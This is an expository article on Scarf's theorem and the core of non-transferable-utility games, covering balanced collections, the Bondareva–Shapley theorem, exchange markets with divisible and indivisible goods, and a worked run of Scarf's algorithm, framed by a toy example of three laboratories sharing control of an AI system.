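# Scarf's theorem on the core of games without transferable utility, and what it says about sharing control of an AI

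## Coalitions, payoff sets and the core

Scarf's theorem is a result in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can gain by making binding agreements. The American economist Herbert Scarf published it in 1967. It gives a condition under which a group of people, firms or states can settle on an outcome that no smaller group among them would do better to abandon. The condition applies even when the members cannot pay one another. Economists first used the theorem to study markets. The same question arises when several parties share control of an AI system. They have to agree on one set of objectives for it, some of them may be able to leave and build their own, and their disagreement may not be about money.

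Suppose three laboratories must agree on one way of running a shared AI system. Each laboratory scores outcomes on its own scale. A laboratory that leaves alone gets 1. If laboratories 1 and 2 leave together, they can build a decent system, and each gets 3. The other two pairs lack the skills to build a joint system, so their members get 1 each. If all three stay, they can choose arrangement P, which gives laboratories 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 4, 2 and 3 respectively, or arrangement R, which gives them 2, 2 and 6.

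R has a larger total than P, 10 against 9, but it is unstable because laboratories 1 and 2 get 2 each under R and would get 3 each by leaving together. P is stable because, although laboratory 2 would like to leave with laboratory 1, laboratory 1 would drop from 4 to 3 and so would refuse. These three parties therefore have at least one stable arrangement. Some other groups of three have none, and Scarf's theorem concerns how to tell which groups have one.

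### Payoff sets and blocking

A coalition is any group of one or more players, and the grand coalition, N, is the group of all players. A payoff vector lists one number for each player. The payoff set V(S) of a coalition S contains the payoff vectors that S can secure for its members by acting alone. It does not restrict outsiders' payoffs, because S does not decide them. In the example, V({1,2}) contains every vector that gives laboratories 1 and 2 at most 3 each, whatever it gives laboratory 3. V(N) contains every vector that is at or below P, or at or below R, in all three coordinates. The players and the coalitions' payoff sets together form a non-transferable utility (NTU) game.

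A coalition blocks an outcome if it can secure strictly more for each of its members. The core is the set of outcomes that the grand coalition can achieve and that no coalition blocks. The grand coalition can also block, so the core excludes any outcome that all the players could improve on together.

The core is older than this general form of it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the subject in 1944, used the core, and Donald Gillies first defined it explicitly, though only for games in which players can transfer payoffs freely to one another. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments* (Aumann and Peleg, 1960) extended another of the founders' concepts, the stable set, to games without such transfers. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) did the same for the core, describing each coalition by a set of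 payoff vectors instead of the single number used in the older theory.

Aumann also noticed that "can secure" has two meanings. In his example, two partners face one outsider. The partners choose between joint moves a and b, and the outsider chooses between c and d. If a meets c, the first partner gains 1 and the second loses 1. If b meets d, the reverse happens. The other two combinations leave both partners at 0. If the partners learn the outsider's move first, they can always get 0 each by answering c with b and d with a. If they must commit first, the outsider has a reply that gives one of them an expected loss, whichever move they choose or whatever odds they set between the two. Aumann's α-effectiveness is the stricter sense, in which the coalition commits first, and his β-effectiveness is the looser one. The difference matters only where outsiders can affect what the coalition's members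 get.

Kaneko and Wooders's *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games* lists three conditions on payoff sets that recur throughout the literature. One is that the sets must be closed, which means that a coalition can reach any payoff vector it can get arbitrarily close to. Suppose a single player can get any payoff below 1 but not 1 itself. Whatever payoff she accepts, she could have had slightly more, so the core is empty even though there is no conflict between players.

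The sets must also be comprehensive, meaning that a coalition that can secure some payoffs can also secure any lower ones, for example by throwing something away. V(S) is then a solid region with an upper boundary, and S blocks a vector exactly when the vector lies strictly inside that region. Comprehensiveness also makes coalitions comparable. If one coalition can give player 1 exactly 3 and another can give her exactly 5, both can give her 3, so we can ask whether a single payoff vector is feasible for several coalitions at once.

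Finally, the part of V(S) in which each member gets at least what she could get alone must be bounded. If two players could raise both their payoffs without limit, they could improve on any agreement. Payoffs in V(S) need no lower bound, since no player would accept less than she can get alone.

Aumann also required convexity, because his players could randomise together. A lottery (a random choice between outcomes) at even odds between P and R would give the three laboratories expected payoffs of 3, 2 and 4.5, a vector that lies below neither P nor R. Without lotteries, V(N) does not contain that vector and is not convex. Scarf's theorem still applies, because the version in *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (Bludov and Musin, 2025) has no convexity condition.

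The word "strictly" in the definition of blocking matters because the existence of a stable outcome can depend on it. Under a more permissive test, a coalition could block whenever it can make some member better off and none worse off, which is how economists usually judge whether an allocation is efficient. Suppose that player 1 can work with player 2 or with player 3, that a working pair gets 1 each, and that whoever is left over gets 0. The two outcomes to consider are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Both are in the core under the strict test, since player 1 never gets more than 1 and so never gains by switching partners. Neither is in the core under the permissive test, because players 1 and 3 can move from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1), which helps player 3 and leaves player 1 no worse off, and players 1 and 2 can then move back in the same way. A general existence theorem for the permissive test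 would therefore need stronger assumptions than Scarf's.

If players can pay each other, the two tests are equivalent, because a member who gains can share a little with those who would otherwise be indifferent. Payments would also change who gets what in this game. Player 3 would offer player 1 more than half of the pair's total of 2, player 2 would have to match the offer, and the only division left in the core would give player 1 everything.

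### Why payoffs may not be transferable

In a game with transferable utility (a TU game), each coalition S has a single total, v(S), which it can divide among its members in any way. V(S) then contains every vector of members' payoffs that add up to at most v(S). A TU game is therefore an NTU game whose payoff sets have this form, and S blocks an outcome exactly when its members' payoffs in that outcome add up to less than v(S).

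Kaneko and Wooders separate two assumptions behind this convenient picture. The rules must permit side payments. And each player must value an extra unit of money equally, whatever else happens and however much she already has, so that a transfer of one unit lowers one player's utility by one and raises another's by one. Either assumption can fail without the other. Voters may value money in this way but live under a law against selling votes. Or payment may be legal, but some of the money may be lost in the transfer. In an example from Bludov and Musin, only one of two partners can receive the fee for their work, and she must pay the bank to pass on a share.

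Sometimes there is no common currency. In the opening example, each laboratory's points are on a private scale, so one laboratory cannot transfer points to another. If it could, laboratory 3 does so well under R that it would be willing to give 1.5 points to each of the others. The payoffs would then be (3.5, 3.5, 3), and laboratories 1 and 2 would no longer want to leave. Money might substitute for points if the laboratories disagreed about profits. But if laboratory 1 objects to R because it thinks some use of the system is wrong, a payment may not address the objection.

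Transfers can make agreement harder. Kaneko and Wooders describe three voters who choose between alternatives x and y by majority. Voters 1 and 2 each value x at 10 and y at 0. Voter 3 values x at 0 and y at 15. If the voters can't pay each other, voters 1 and 2 choose x, and the outcome (10, 10, 0) is in the core. If they can, voter 3 can offer voter 1 a payment of 12 to vote for y, which leaves 12 for voter 1 and 3 for voter 3, and both prefer that to x. Voter 2 can then make a counteroffer, and no division of the gains ends the bidding, so the core is empty.

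### Balanced collections

In the voting game each pair of voters has an attractive alternative to whatever the three agree on, and every voter belongs to two pairs. Balanced collections make it possible to measure this kind of pressure. A collection of coalitions is balanced if one can attach a nonnegative weight $\lambda_S$ to each coalition S in it so that, for every player i, the weights of the coalitions containing i sum to 1:

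$$\sum_{S \ni i} \lambda_S = 1 \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

These numbers are the balancing weights. Bludov and Musin interpret them as lengths of time, an idea they take from the economist Vladimir Danilov. Each player has one unit of time to divide among coalitions, and a coalition runs for a given length of time only if all its members put in that much. A collection is balanced if the players can use up all their time on its coalitions. Three players can do this with the three pairs if each pair meets for half the time, since each player belongs to two pairs. They cannot do it with only {1,2} and {1,3}, since players 2 and 3 would each need all of player 1's time.

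The coalitions can differ in size and weight. For four players, Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2023), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, give the collection {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3,4}. Player 1 spends a third of her time in each of the three pairs, and each of the others spends a third with player 1 and two thirds in the coalition of three.

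A balanced collection is minimal if no smaller collection inside it is balanced. There are six minimal balanced collections for three players. The last column of the table gives the condition each one imposes on the totals of a TU game.

| Coalitions | Weights | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 1 | v(N) ≤ v(N), always true |
| {1,2}, {3} | 1, 1 | v({1,2}) + v({3}) ≤ v(N) |
| {1,3}, {2} | 1, 1 | v({1,3}) + v({2}) ≤ v(N) |
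| {2,3}, {1} | 1, 1 | v({2,3}) + v({1}) ≤ v(N) |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1, 1, 1 | v({1}) + v({2}) + v({3}) ≤ v(N) |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | ½, ½, ½ | ½ [v({1,2}) + v({1,3}) + v({2,3})] ≤ v(N) |

The first five rows partition the players into separate groups, and their conditions hold whenever the grand coalition can do at least as well as its parts working side by side. In the last row the pairs overlap, so they could never all operate full time. The voting game violates this row's condition. Its pairs have totals of 20, 15 and 15, and half their sum is 25, but the three voters together have only 20.

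### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

The Soviet mathematician Olga Bondareva proved in 1963 that conditions of this kind settle the matter for TU games, and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, reached the result independently. A TU game has a nonempty core if and only if every balanced collection, with its balancing weights, satisfies

$$\sum_{S} \lambda_S \, v(S) \le v(N).$$

One direction takes a line of algebra. If x is in the core, the members of each coalition S together receive at least v(S). Multiplying each of these inequalities by $\lambda_S$ and adding them up gives $\sum_S \lambda_S v(S) \le \sum_i x_i$, because the weights on the coalitions containing any given player sum to 1. The right side is the total of all payoffs, which is at most v(N).

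The other direction needs linear programming duality, which was Bondareva's route. Ask for the smallest total payment that would satisfy every coalition:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i} x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every coalition } S.$$

The smallest total payoff that satisfies every coalition is at least v(N), because the grand coalition must be satisfied too. If it equals v(N), the players can divide v(N) in a way that satisfies every coalition, and that division is in the core; otherwise the core is empty. Every linear program of this kind has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual has one variable for each coalition and maximises $\sum_S \lambda_S v(S)$ over nonnegative weights that sum to 1 for each player. These are the balancing weights. The smallest total payoff therefore equals the largest weighted total that any balanced collection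 can produce, so the core is nonempty exactly when that largest total does not exceed v(N).

Most balanced collections allow infinitely many choices of weights, so they can't all be checked one by one, but checking the minimal collections is enough. For example, suppose all three pairs have weight ¼ each and all three single players have weight ½ each, so that every player's weights sum to 1. Raising each pair's weight by some amount and lowering each single player's weight by twice that amount keeps the sums at 1. Continuing until the single players reach 0 leaves the three pairs at ½ each, and the opposite shift leaves the three single players at 1 each. The original weights are exactly halfway between these two results, so their inequality is the average of two inequalities already in the table and adds no new condition. *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (Bludov and Zuev, 2025)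 uses the same shift in weights to show that a minimal balanced collection on n players has at most n coalitions and only one possible set of weights.

The list of minimal collections depends only on the number of players, so the same list works for every game of that size. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues counted 42 collections for four players, 1,292 for five and 132,422,036 for seven. Apart from the trivial condition for N, none of the inequalities follows from the rest, so no other collection can be dropped from the list.

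The standard example of an empty core is a game in which any two of three players can take one unit and divide it as they like. A single player gets nothing, and all three together also have one unit. Any pair can block an equal split of ⅓ each by taking ½ each. If players 1 and 2 do this, player 3 can offer player 1 a split of 0.7 for player 1 and 0.3 for player 3. Player 2, now left with nothing, can then offer player 3 an even split, and this can continue indefinitely. Every division can be blocked, because an unblocked one would have to give each pair at least 1 in total. Adding these three conditions counts each player's payoff twice, so the payoffs would have to sum to at least 3/2, and the players have only 1. Giving each pair a weight of ½ leads to the same result, since the weighted total is ½ + ½ + ½ = 3/2.

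The smallest total payoff that would satisfy everybody gives each player ½. Each pair could provide this for its two members, but the three players cannot all have it at once. This payoff vector belongs to what game theorists call the fractional core, the set of payoff vectors that no coalition blocks and that are feasible for every coalition in some balanced collection.

Coalitions in an NTU game have no single totals to weight and add, so Scarf kept the balanced collections but compared payoff vectors directly. His condition requires that any payoff vector feasible for every coalition in a balanced collection also be feasible for the grand coalition. For TU games, this is equivalent to the inequalities above. For NTU games in general, as Bludov and Musin note, the condition is sufficient but not necessary for a nonempty core.

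## A market with convex preferences and Scarf's balancedness condition

An NTU game is balanced if, for every balanced collection $\mathcal{B}$ of coalitions,

$$\bigcap_{S \in \mathcal{B}} V(S) \subseteq V(N).$$

The left side contains the payoff vectors that every coalition in the collection could secure for its members. Scarf's theorem, from *The Core of an N Person Game*, states that every balanced NTU game has a nonempty core, provided its payoff sets are closed, comprehensive and bounded in the sense described above.

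The balancing weights are used only to determine which collections are balanced, and the condition itself doesn't involve multiplying or adding payoffs. As in TU games, we only need to check the minimal balanced collections. The reason is simpler here, since adding a coalition to a collection adds a requirement, so the intersection cannot get larger. For three players, this leaves the six collections in the table above.

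When the coalitions partition the players, the condition is weak. Martínez Mori and Toriello (2026), in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities*, interpret it as the requirement that a coalition can only benefit from joining the grand coalition. The opening example with three laboratories doesn't meet even this requirement. If laboratories 1 and 2 work together and laboratory 3 works alone, they can get (3, 3, 1), and neither P nor R gives all three at least that much. P is still in the core, so a game can have a nonempty core without being balanced. If the three could also stay together in name while laboratories 1 and 2 ran one system and laboratory 3 ran another, V(N) would contain (3, 3, 1) and the game would be balanced.

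The proof has a hard step and an easy one. The hard step is to show that every NTU game, balanced or not, has a nonempty fractional core, a result Bludov and Musin extract from Scarf's proof. The easy step is to show that if the game is balanced, any vector in the fractional core is also feasible for the grand coalition and so is in the core. Scarf proved the hard step using a lemma about matrices, and Shapley later proved it using coverings of a simplex.

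### The condition in TU games

Suppose that the Bondareva–Shapley inequalities hold in a TU game, and that x is feasible for every coalition S in a balanced collection, so that its members' payoffs add up to at most v(S). Then

$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = \sum_{S} \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} x_i \le \sum_{S} \lambda_S\, v(S) \le v(N),$$

so x is feasible for the grand coalition. The first equality holds because the weights of each player's coalitions sum to 1.

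For the converse, suppose the game meets Scarf's condition, and take any minimal balanced collection. The equations $\sum_{i \in S} x_i = v(S)$, one for each coalition S in the collection, always have a solution x, because their left sides are linearly independent. A minimal collection, as already mentioned, has only one set of balancing weights, and *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (Shapley, 1972) adds that they are all positive. If one left side were a combination of the others, we could shift the weights slightly without changing any player's sum, so the weights would not be unique. The solution x is feasible for every coalition in the collection, so by Scarf's condition it is feasible for N, and its total is at most v(N). That total equals $\sum_S \lambda_S v(S)$, which gives the Bondareva–Shapley inequality.

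### Averaging the trades

Scarf's main example was a market without money. Each trader i starts with a bundle of goods $a^i$ and ranks bundles by a continuous utility function $u_i$. A coalition S can redistribute its members' goods among them in any way. A payoff vector α is therefore in V(S) if some redistribution within S gives each member i utility of at least $\alpha_i$.

Preferences must be convex, meaning that if two bundles each give a trader at least a certain level of utility, so does any mixture of them. A trader who likes four apples and four loaves exactly as much as four apples and four cheeses must be at least as happy with four apples, two loaves and two cheeses. Economists call a utility function with this property quasi-concave.

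Under these assumptions the market is a balanced game, and the proof is short. Take a balanced collection with weights $\lambda_S$ and a payoff vector α that is feasible for every coalition in it. For each coalition S, choose a redistribution that achieves α for its members, and let $x^{i,S}$ be the bundle that trader i gets in it. Now give each trader the weighted average of the bundles she would get in her various coalitions:

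$$x^i = \sum_{S \ni i} \lambda_S\, x^{i,S}.$$

The weights in this sum add up to 1, so $x^i$ is a mixture of bundles that are each worth at least $\alpha_i$ to trader i. By convexity, $x^i$ is worth at least $\alpha_i$ too.

It remains to check that there are enough goods to go round:

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{i \in N} x^i &= \sum_{i \in N} \sum_{S \ni i} \lambda_S\, x^{i,S} \\
&= \sum_{S} \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} x^{i,S} \\
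&= \sum_{S} \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} a^i \\
&= \sum_{i \in N} a^i \sum_{S \ni i} \lambda_S \\
&= \sum_{i \in N} a^i.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line sums the same bundles by coalition instead of by trader. The third holds because each coalition distributes exactly what its members brought. The fourth regroups by trader, and the last uses the balancing weights again. The averaged bundles use exactly the total endowment, so the grand coalition can achieve α.

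Suppose trader 1 has 8 apples, trader 2 has 8 loaves and trader 3 has 8 cheeses, and they can divide these goods as finely as they like. Each trader's payoff is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts she holds. A trader alone gets √8, or about 2.83. If two traders swap half their goods, each holds 4 units of two goods and gets 2 + 2 = 4. The vector (4, 4, 4) is therefore feasible for each of the three pairs, which form a balanced collection with weights of ½. The table lists bundles in the order apples, loaves, cheeses.

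| Trader | Bundles in her two pairs | Average | Payoff from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 4, 0) and (4, 0, 4) | (4, 2, 2) | 4.83 |
| 2 | (4, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 4) | (2, 4, 2) | 4.83 |
| 3 | (4, 0, 4) and (0, 4, 4) | (2, 2, 4) | 4.83 |

The averages add up to 8 of each good, and everybody gets more than 4. But the averaged trade is not in the core, because the grand coalition can block it by dividing every good into equal thirds, which gives each trader about 4.90. The equal division is in the core, because the two members of a pair can never both get more than 4. Averaging proves that the game is balanced, and Scarf's theorem then guarantees that a core outcome exists, without identifying it.

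The proof also works when traders can produce goods. Shapley lets each trader carry out one act of production, chosen from a convex set of possibilities, and averages these acts in the same way. A recent application, *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (2025), concerns agents who supply one another with data. It shows that their game is balanced if the payoffs from data are concave (each extra amount adds no more than the last) and the costs are convex (each extra amount costs at least as much as the last). In that case, an agent who averages several exchanges gets at least the average payoff and bears at most the average cost.

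Some assumptions are harder to relax. The goods must be divisible, because otherwise half of a bundle may not be a possible bundle. Preferences must be convex. A trader who would enjoy either of two medicines, but would be ill if she took half a dose of each, may lose from averaging. Consumption must also be private, because the proof checks trader 1's payoff only in the coalitions she belongs to. In the example, a third of the averaged trade comes from what traders 2 and 3 would do as a pair, and the proof assumes that trader 1 does not mind how much cheese they eat. For goods that everybody consumes jointly, Martínez Mori and Toriello also have to assume that nothing a coalition would choose to produce harms any player.

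### Houses and shoes

Echenique, Goel and Lee (2022), in *Stable allocations in discrete economies*, give a market with indivisible goods and an empty core. Three people each own a left shoe and a right shoe. Each wants one of each kind but is particular about which ones. L1 is the left shoe that person 1 owns, and so on. Each person prefers only two combinations to her own pair:

| Person | First choice | Second choice |
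|---|---|---|
| 1 | L1, R2 | L3, R1 |
| 2 | L2, R3 | L2, R1 |
| 3 | L1, R3 | L3, R2 |

If persons 1 and 2 swap right shoes, person 1 gets her first choice and person 2 her second. Person 2 would then rather swap right shoes with person 3, which gives person 2 R3 and gives person 3 a better pair than her own. But person 3 would rather swap left shoes with person 1, who agrees because she has lost her partner. Person 1 would then rather swap right shoes with person 2 again.

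A first choice scores 2, a second choice 1 and one's own pair 0. Each pair of people can give both of its members at least 1, so (1, 1, 1) is feasible for all three pairs. The grand coalition cannot achieve it. If person 1 takes L1 and R2, each of the combinations that person 3 wants has lost a shoe. If person 1 takes L3 and R1, person 2 needs R3, and person 3 can have neither combination. The calculation about the total endowment still works because the averages assign every shoe exactly once, but they assign the shoes in halves, and shoes cannot be divided.

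Sometimes one can turn the fractions back into whole objects. Shapley and Scarf's 1974 paper *On Cores and Indivisibility* does so for a market without money in which each person owns one house and wants exactly one house. The survey *Matching markets* describes this as arguably the simplest exchange economy imaginable. Suppose that any two of three owners would be willing to swap. Averaging the three swaps with weights of ½ gives each owner half of each of the other two houses. These halves can be rearranged into whole houses in two ways. Either owner 1 gets house 2, owner 2 gets house 3 and owner 3 gets house 1, or the rotation is reversed. In both cases, each owner gets a house she would have accepted in a swap, so no payoff falls below the level that the pairs could secure.

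This works for any number of owners. The averaged shares form a square table with a row for each owner and a column for each house. Every row sums to 1 because an owner's weights do, and every column sums to 1 because a house is available exactly when its owner is. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any such table is a weighted average of assignments of whole houses. Each of these assignments gives every owner a house of which she already had a share, and all such houses were good enough for her. The grand coalition can therefore pick any of these assignments.

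The same method fails for the shoes because it has to round left and right shoes separately. There are two ways to round each kind, so there are four combinations. In each one, person 1 or person 3 ends up with a pair she likes no better than her own, even though each shoe in it came from a pair she wanted.

David Gale found a way to reach the core of a housing market without Scarf's theorem. Each owner points to the owner of her favourite house. At least one cycle must form, and each owner in it takes the house she pointed to and leaves. The remaining owners repeat the process with the remaining houses. No coalition can block the result, because the first of its members to leave could do better only with a house taken in an earlier round, and that house's owner is not in the coalition. Roth and Postlewaite showed in *Weak Versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods* that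 the core under the strict test for blocking is never empty, even when owners are indifferent between houses. Under the more permissive test, indifference can leave the core empty. When nobody is indifferent, that core contains exactly one allocation, the one a competitive market would produce.

Gale's method does not extend easily to people who want several objects, and Echenique and colleagues return to rounding for this case. In one of their models, each person classifies objects as acceptable or unacceptable and cares only about how many acceptable ones she gets. Averaging gives a table of fractional shares in which each person's row sums to at least her target number. The procedure then traces a path through the fractional entries, alternately along rows and columns. When the path closes into a loop, the procedure adds a small amount to every second entry and subtracts it from the others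 until one of them becomes 0 or 1. Row and column sums do not change, so nobody's total falls. Repeating this eventually gives everyone her target number of whole objects. A more elaborate version covers people who can use at most one house, one car and one boat, again if each object is either acceptable or not. The published version, *Stable allocations in discrete exchange economies* (2024), calls the technique "convexify then round".

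With finer preferences, the core can be empty again. Hideo Konishi, Thomas Quint and Jun Wako constructed such a market with four people and two kinds of goods. Echenique and colleagues show that each person in it could be adding a score for the left shoe to a score for the right shoe, so the core can be empty even when shoes don't have to match.

They also give a condition that avoids averaging. Suppose that whenever two coalitions, which may overlap, can each carry out some trade, their union can give every member at least the payoff she would get in her coalition's trade, or the worse of the two payoffs if she belongs to both. Then one can merge the coalitions of a balanced collection one at a time until everybody is included, without giving anyone less than her payoff in α. This requirement is strong, and the shoe market violates it because persons 1 and 3 compete for the same shoes when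 their trades with person 2 are combined.

When a fractional solution cannot be rounded exactly, extra goods may cover the shortfall. *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* (2026) applies this idea to exchanges among patients who have willing but incompatible donors. It uses Scarf's lemma to find a stable fractional exchange, rounds it to whole transplants, and adds altruistic donors to keep the result stable.

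### Only the order of each player's payoffs matters

Shapley remarks that his treatment uses only the "ordinal and topological structure" of the space of payoffs. Suppose one player changes her scale by a continuous, strictly increasing function, for example by squaring payoffs that are all positive. Every payoff set changes shape, but each feasible vector corresponds to exactly one vector on the new scale, which is feasible for the same coalitions. A vector that lay in every set V(S) of a collection still does, and it lies in V(N) exactly when it did before, so the game is balanced after the change if and only if it was balanced before. The core also stays the same, up to the change of scale, because a payoff that was strictly higher on the old scale is strictly higher on the new one.

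If trader 1 in the market with apples, loaves and cheeses squares her payoffs, the vector (4, 4, 4) becomes (16, 4, 4), and the averaged trade gives about (23.3, 4.83, 4.83), which is still better for everyone. This change would invalidate the sums in the Bondareva–Shapley inequality, because they add one player's units to another's. It does not affect the convexity of preferences, which depends only on how each trader ranks bundles. The laboratories in the opening example, each with its private scale, could therefore check Scarf's condition without agreeing on how to convert points from one scale to another.

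Lotteries limit this freedom, because a coalition that can randomise has expected payoffs in its payoff set, and these depend on more than the order of outcomes. An even chance of 0 or 4 has an expected payoff of 2, the same as a sure payoff of 2. If the payoffs are squared, the lottery's expected payoff becomes 8 and the sure payoff becomes 4. Players can still choose their own zero point and unit, but a change like squaring alters how they rank lotteries and so gives a different game.

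## Three players who can only work in pairs: the proof by Scarf's lemma

Scarf's proof includes a procedure for finding an unblocked payoff vector when each coalition has a finite list of options. One can carry it out by hand in a small game. Suppose three players can only work in pairs, and a player without a partner gets 0. Each pair has one way of working together, which gives 2 to one partner and 1 to the other.

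| Pair | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 2 | 1 | – |
| {2,3} | – | 2 | 1 |
| {3,1} | 1 | – | 2 |

Player 1 would most like to work with player 2, player 2 with player 3, and player 3 with player 1. Each player's favourite partner therefore prefers the third player, but everyone would rather work with either of the others than alone.

Suppose only one pair can form. If it is {1,2}, the payoffs are (2, 1, 0). Players 2 and 3 can block this, because working together would raise player 2 from 1 to 2 and player 3 from 0 to 1. If {2,3} forms, the payoffs are (0, 2, 1), and players 3 and 1 can block. If {3,1} forms, the payoffs are (1, 0, 2), and players 1 and 2 can block. If nobody works, any pair can block. If players discard some of their payoffs, blocking only becomes easier, so the core is empty.

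*On a lemma of Scarf* (Aharoni and Fleiner, 2001) uses the same cycle of preferences to show that people who must pair up may have no stable way to do so. In the earlier game, where any two of three players could divide one unit, each new pair offered better terms than the last. Here the terms within each pair are fixed, so the instability comes entirely from the choice of partner.

The game also fails Scarf's condition. The three pairs form a balanced collection, and the vector (1, 1, 1) is feasible for each of them, but the grand coalition cannot achieve it when only one pair can form. The procedure will lead to this vector.

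### Two matrices

Scarf's lemma is a statement about two matrices with the same number of rows and columns. To apply it to a game, we give each player a row, and each column stands for a coalition together with one payoff vector that the coalition can secure. A coalition with several options gets several columns. In the pairing game every coalition has one option, so there are six columns, in the order {1}, {2}, {3}, {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,1}:

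$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1&0&1\\0&1&0&1&1&0\\0&0&1&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}0&100&99&2&50&1\\100&0&99&1&2&50\\100&99&0&50&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A has a 1 wherever the player belongs to the coalition, and C records payoffs. The entries of 0, 1 and 2 in C come from the game, and the larger numbers are for players outside the coalition. Their exact values don't matter as long as they exceed every real payoff and the entries for other single players exceed those for larger coalitions. Biró and Fleiner (2016), in *Fractional solutions for capacitated NTU-games, with applications to stable matchings*, use a large number M for the larger coalitions and 2M for the single players. The numbers here vary slightly so that no row contains the same number twice.

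In general, let A and C have n rows, and let b be a list of n nonnegative numbers. The lemma makes three assumptions:

- The first n columns of A form an identity matrix.
- The nonnegative solutions x of Ax = b form a bounded set.
- In each row i of C, the entry in column i is the smallest, and the entries in the other first n columns are larger than all the entries in later columns.

The lemma then guarantees a nonnegative solution x of Ax = b with the following property. For every column k of C there is some row i such that

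$$c_{ik} \le c_{ij} \quad \text{for every column } j \text{ with } x_j > 0.$$

With b = (1, 1, 1), any such x is a set of balancing weights. As we will see, the inequality means that no coalition can block.

### Two kinds of basis

The algorithm works with sets of n columns, where n is three here. Such a set is a feasible basis if its columns in A are linearly independent and Ax = b has a nonnegative solution that uses only those columns. The simplest example is the set of columns {1}, {2} and {3}, in which each player spends all her time alone.

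Choose a set of columns of C, and for each row take the smallest entry among them. Call the resulting list the utility vector u. The set is an ordinal basis if no column of C exceeds u in every row (*Scarf's Algorithm on Arborescence Hypergraphs*, 2024). The three single-player columns do not form an ordinal basis, because their utility vector is (0, 0, 0) and the column (2, 1, 50) for the pair {1,2} exceeds it in every row.

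The columns {2}, {3} and {2,3} form an ordinal basis with u = (50, 0, 0). No column exceeds u in every row, because only {2} and {3} have more than 50 in row 1, and each has a 0 in a lower row. But player 1 can't get a payoff of 50. The 50 appears only because she belongs to none of the three coalitions, which is also why they are not a feasible basis.

Proving the lemma requires finding a set of columns that is a basis of both kinds. The algorithm keeps one basis of each kind, with all but one column in common, and changes them in turn until they are the same. *Scarf's algorithm and stable marriages* (Faenza, He and Sethuraman, 2023) describes the two kinds of change, called pivots.

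A cardinal pivot changes the feasible basis. It brings in the column that is in the ordinal basis but not in the feasible one. As that column's weight rises from 0, the other weights adjust so that Ax = b still holds, until one of them reaches 0 and its column leaves. The simplex method for linear programming uses the same step.

An ordinal pivot then removes the same column from the ordinal basis and finds a replacement:

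1. Compute the smallest entry in each row among the n − 1 columns that remain. One of these columns now supplies the minimum in two rows. In one of the rows it supplied the minimum before, and in the other it has just taken over from the departing column.
2. Find all the columns of C that exceed the new minima in every row except the one where that column supplied the minimum before.
3. Among these candidates, choose the column with the largest entry in the excepted row.

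As a result, u rises for one player, falls for another and stays the same for everyone else. The last step keeps the fall as small as possible.

### Following the path

If b were exactly (1, 1, 1), two weights could reach 0 at the same time, and the rule would not determine which column leaves. The standard remedy is to change b slightly, so we use b = (1, 1+ε, 1+2ε), where ε is a very small positive number. This is as if players 2 and 3 had a little more time than player 1. At the end we can set ε to 0.

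The feasible basis starts as {1}, {2}, {3}. The ordinal basis starts as the same set, but with {1} replaced by {2,3}, the pair with the largest entry in row 1 (50).

In round one, {2,3} enters the feasible basis. As its weight rises, the weights of {2} and {3} fall. Player 2 has slightly less time than player 3, so the weight of {2} reaches 0 first, and {2} leaves the feasible basis and then the ordinal basis. The remaining columns in the ordinal basis, {3} and {2,3}, have row minima of 50, 2 and 0. The minimum in row 1 is still in column {2,3}, and the minimum in row 2 is now there too. The replacement must therefore exceed 2 in row 2 and 0 in row 3. Only {1} and {3,1} do. Their entries in row 1 are 0 and 1, so {3,1} enters because its entry is larger, and u becomes (1, 2, 0).

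In round two, {3,1} enters the feasible basis and takes time from {1} and {3}. Player 3 has only ε left alone, so {3} leaves. In the ordinal basis, the remaining columns {2,3} and {3,1} have row minima of 1, 2 and 1. The column {2,3} has the minimum in row 2, as before, and now also in row 3. The replacement must exceed 1 in rows 1 and 3, which {2} and {1,2} do. Of these, {1,2} has the larger entry in row 2, 1 rather than 0, so it enters and u becomes (1, 1, 1).

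In round three, {1,2} enters the feasible basis. Player 2 takes time from {2,3} to work with player 1. That frees time for player 3, who uses it in {3,1}. Player 1 takes the extra time for both pairs from her time alone, so the weight of {1} falls twice as fast as the weight of {1,2} rises. When the weight of {1} reaches 0, {1} leaves the basis. Both bases then consist of the three pairs, and the algorithm stops.

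| Stage | Feasible basis, with weights | Ordinal basis | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | {1}: 1; {2}: 1+ε; {3}: 1+2ε | {2}, {3}, {2,3} | (50, 0, 0) |
| After round one | {1}: 1; {2,3}: 1+ε; {3}: ε | {3}, {2,3}, {3,1} | (1, 2, 0) |
| After round two | {1}: 1−ε; {2,3}: 1+ε; {3,1}: ε | {2,3}, {3,1}, {1,2} | (1, 1, 1) |
| End | {1,2}: (1−ε)/2; {2,3}: (1+3ε)/2; {3,1}: (1+ε)/2 | {2,3}, {3,1}, {1,2} | (1, 1, 1) |

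Setting ε to 0 gives a weight of ½ to each pair and leaves the utility vector at (1, 1, 1).

### Why the path must end

The algorithm cannot cycle in any game, though one run of three rounds doesn't prove this. Kintali (2008), in *Complexity of Scarf's Lemma and Related Problems*, sets out the argument by treating the algorithm as a walk through a graph.

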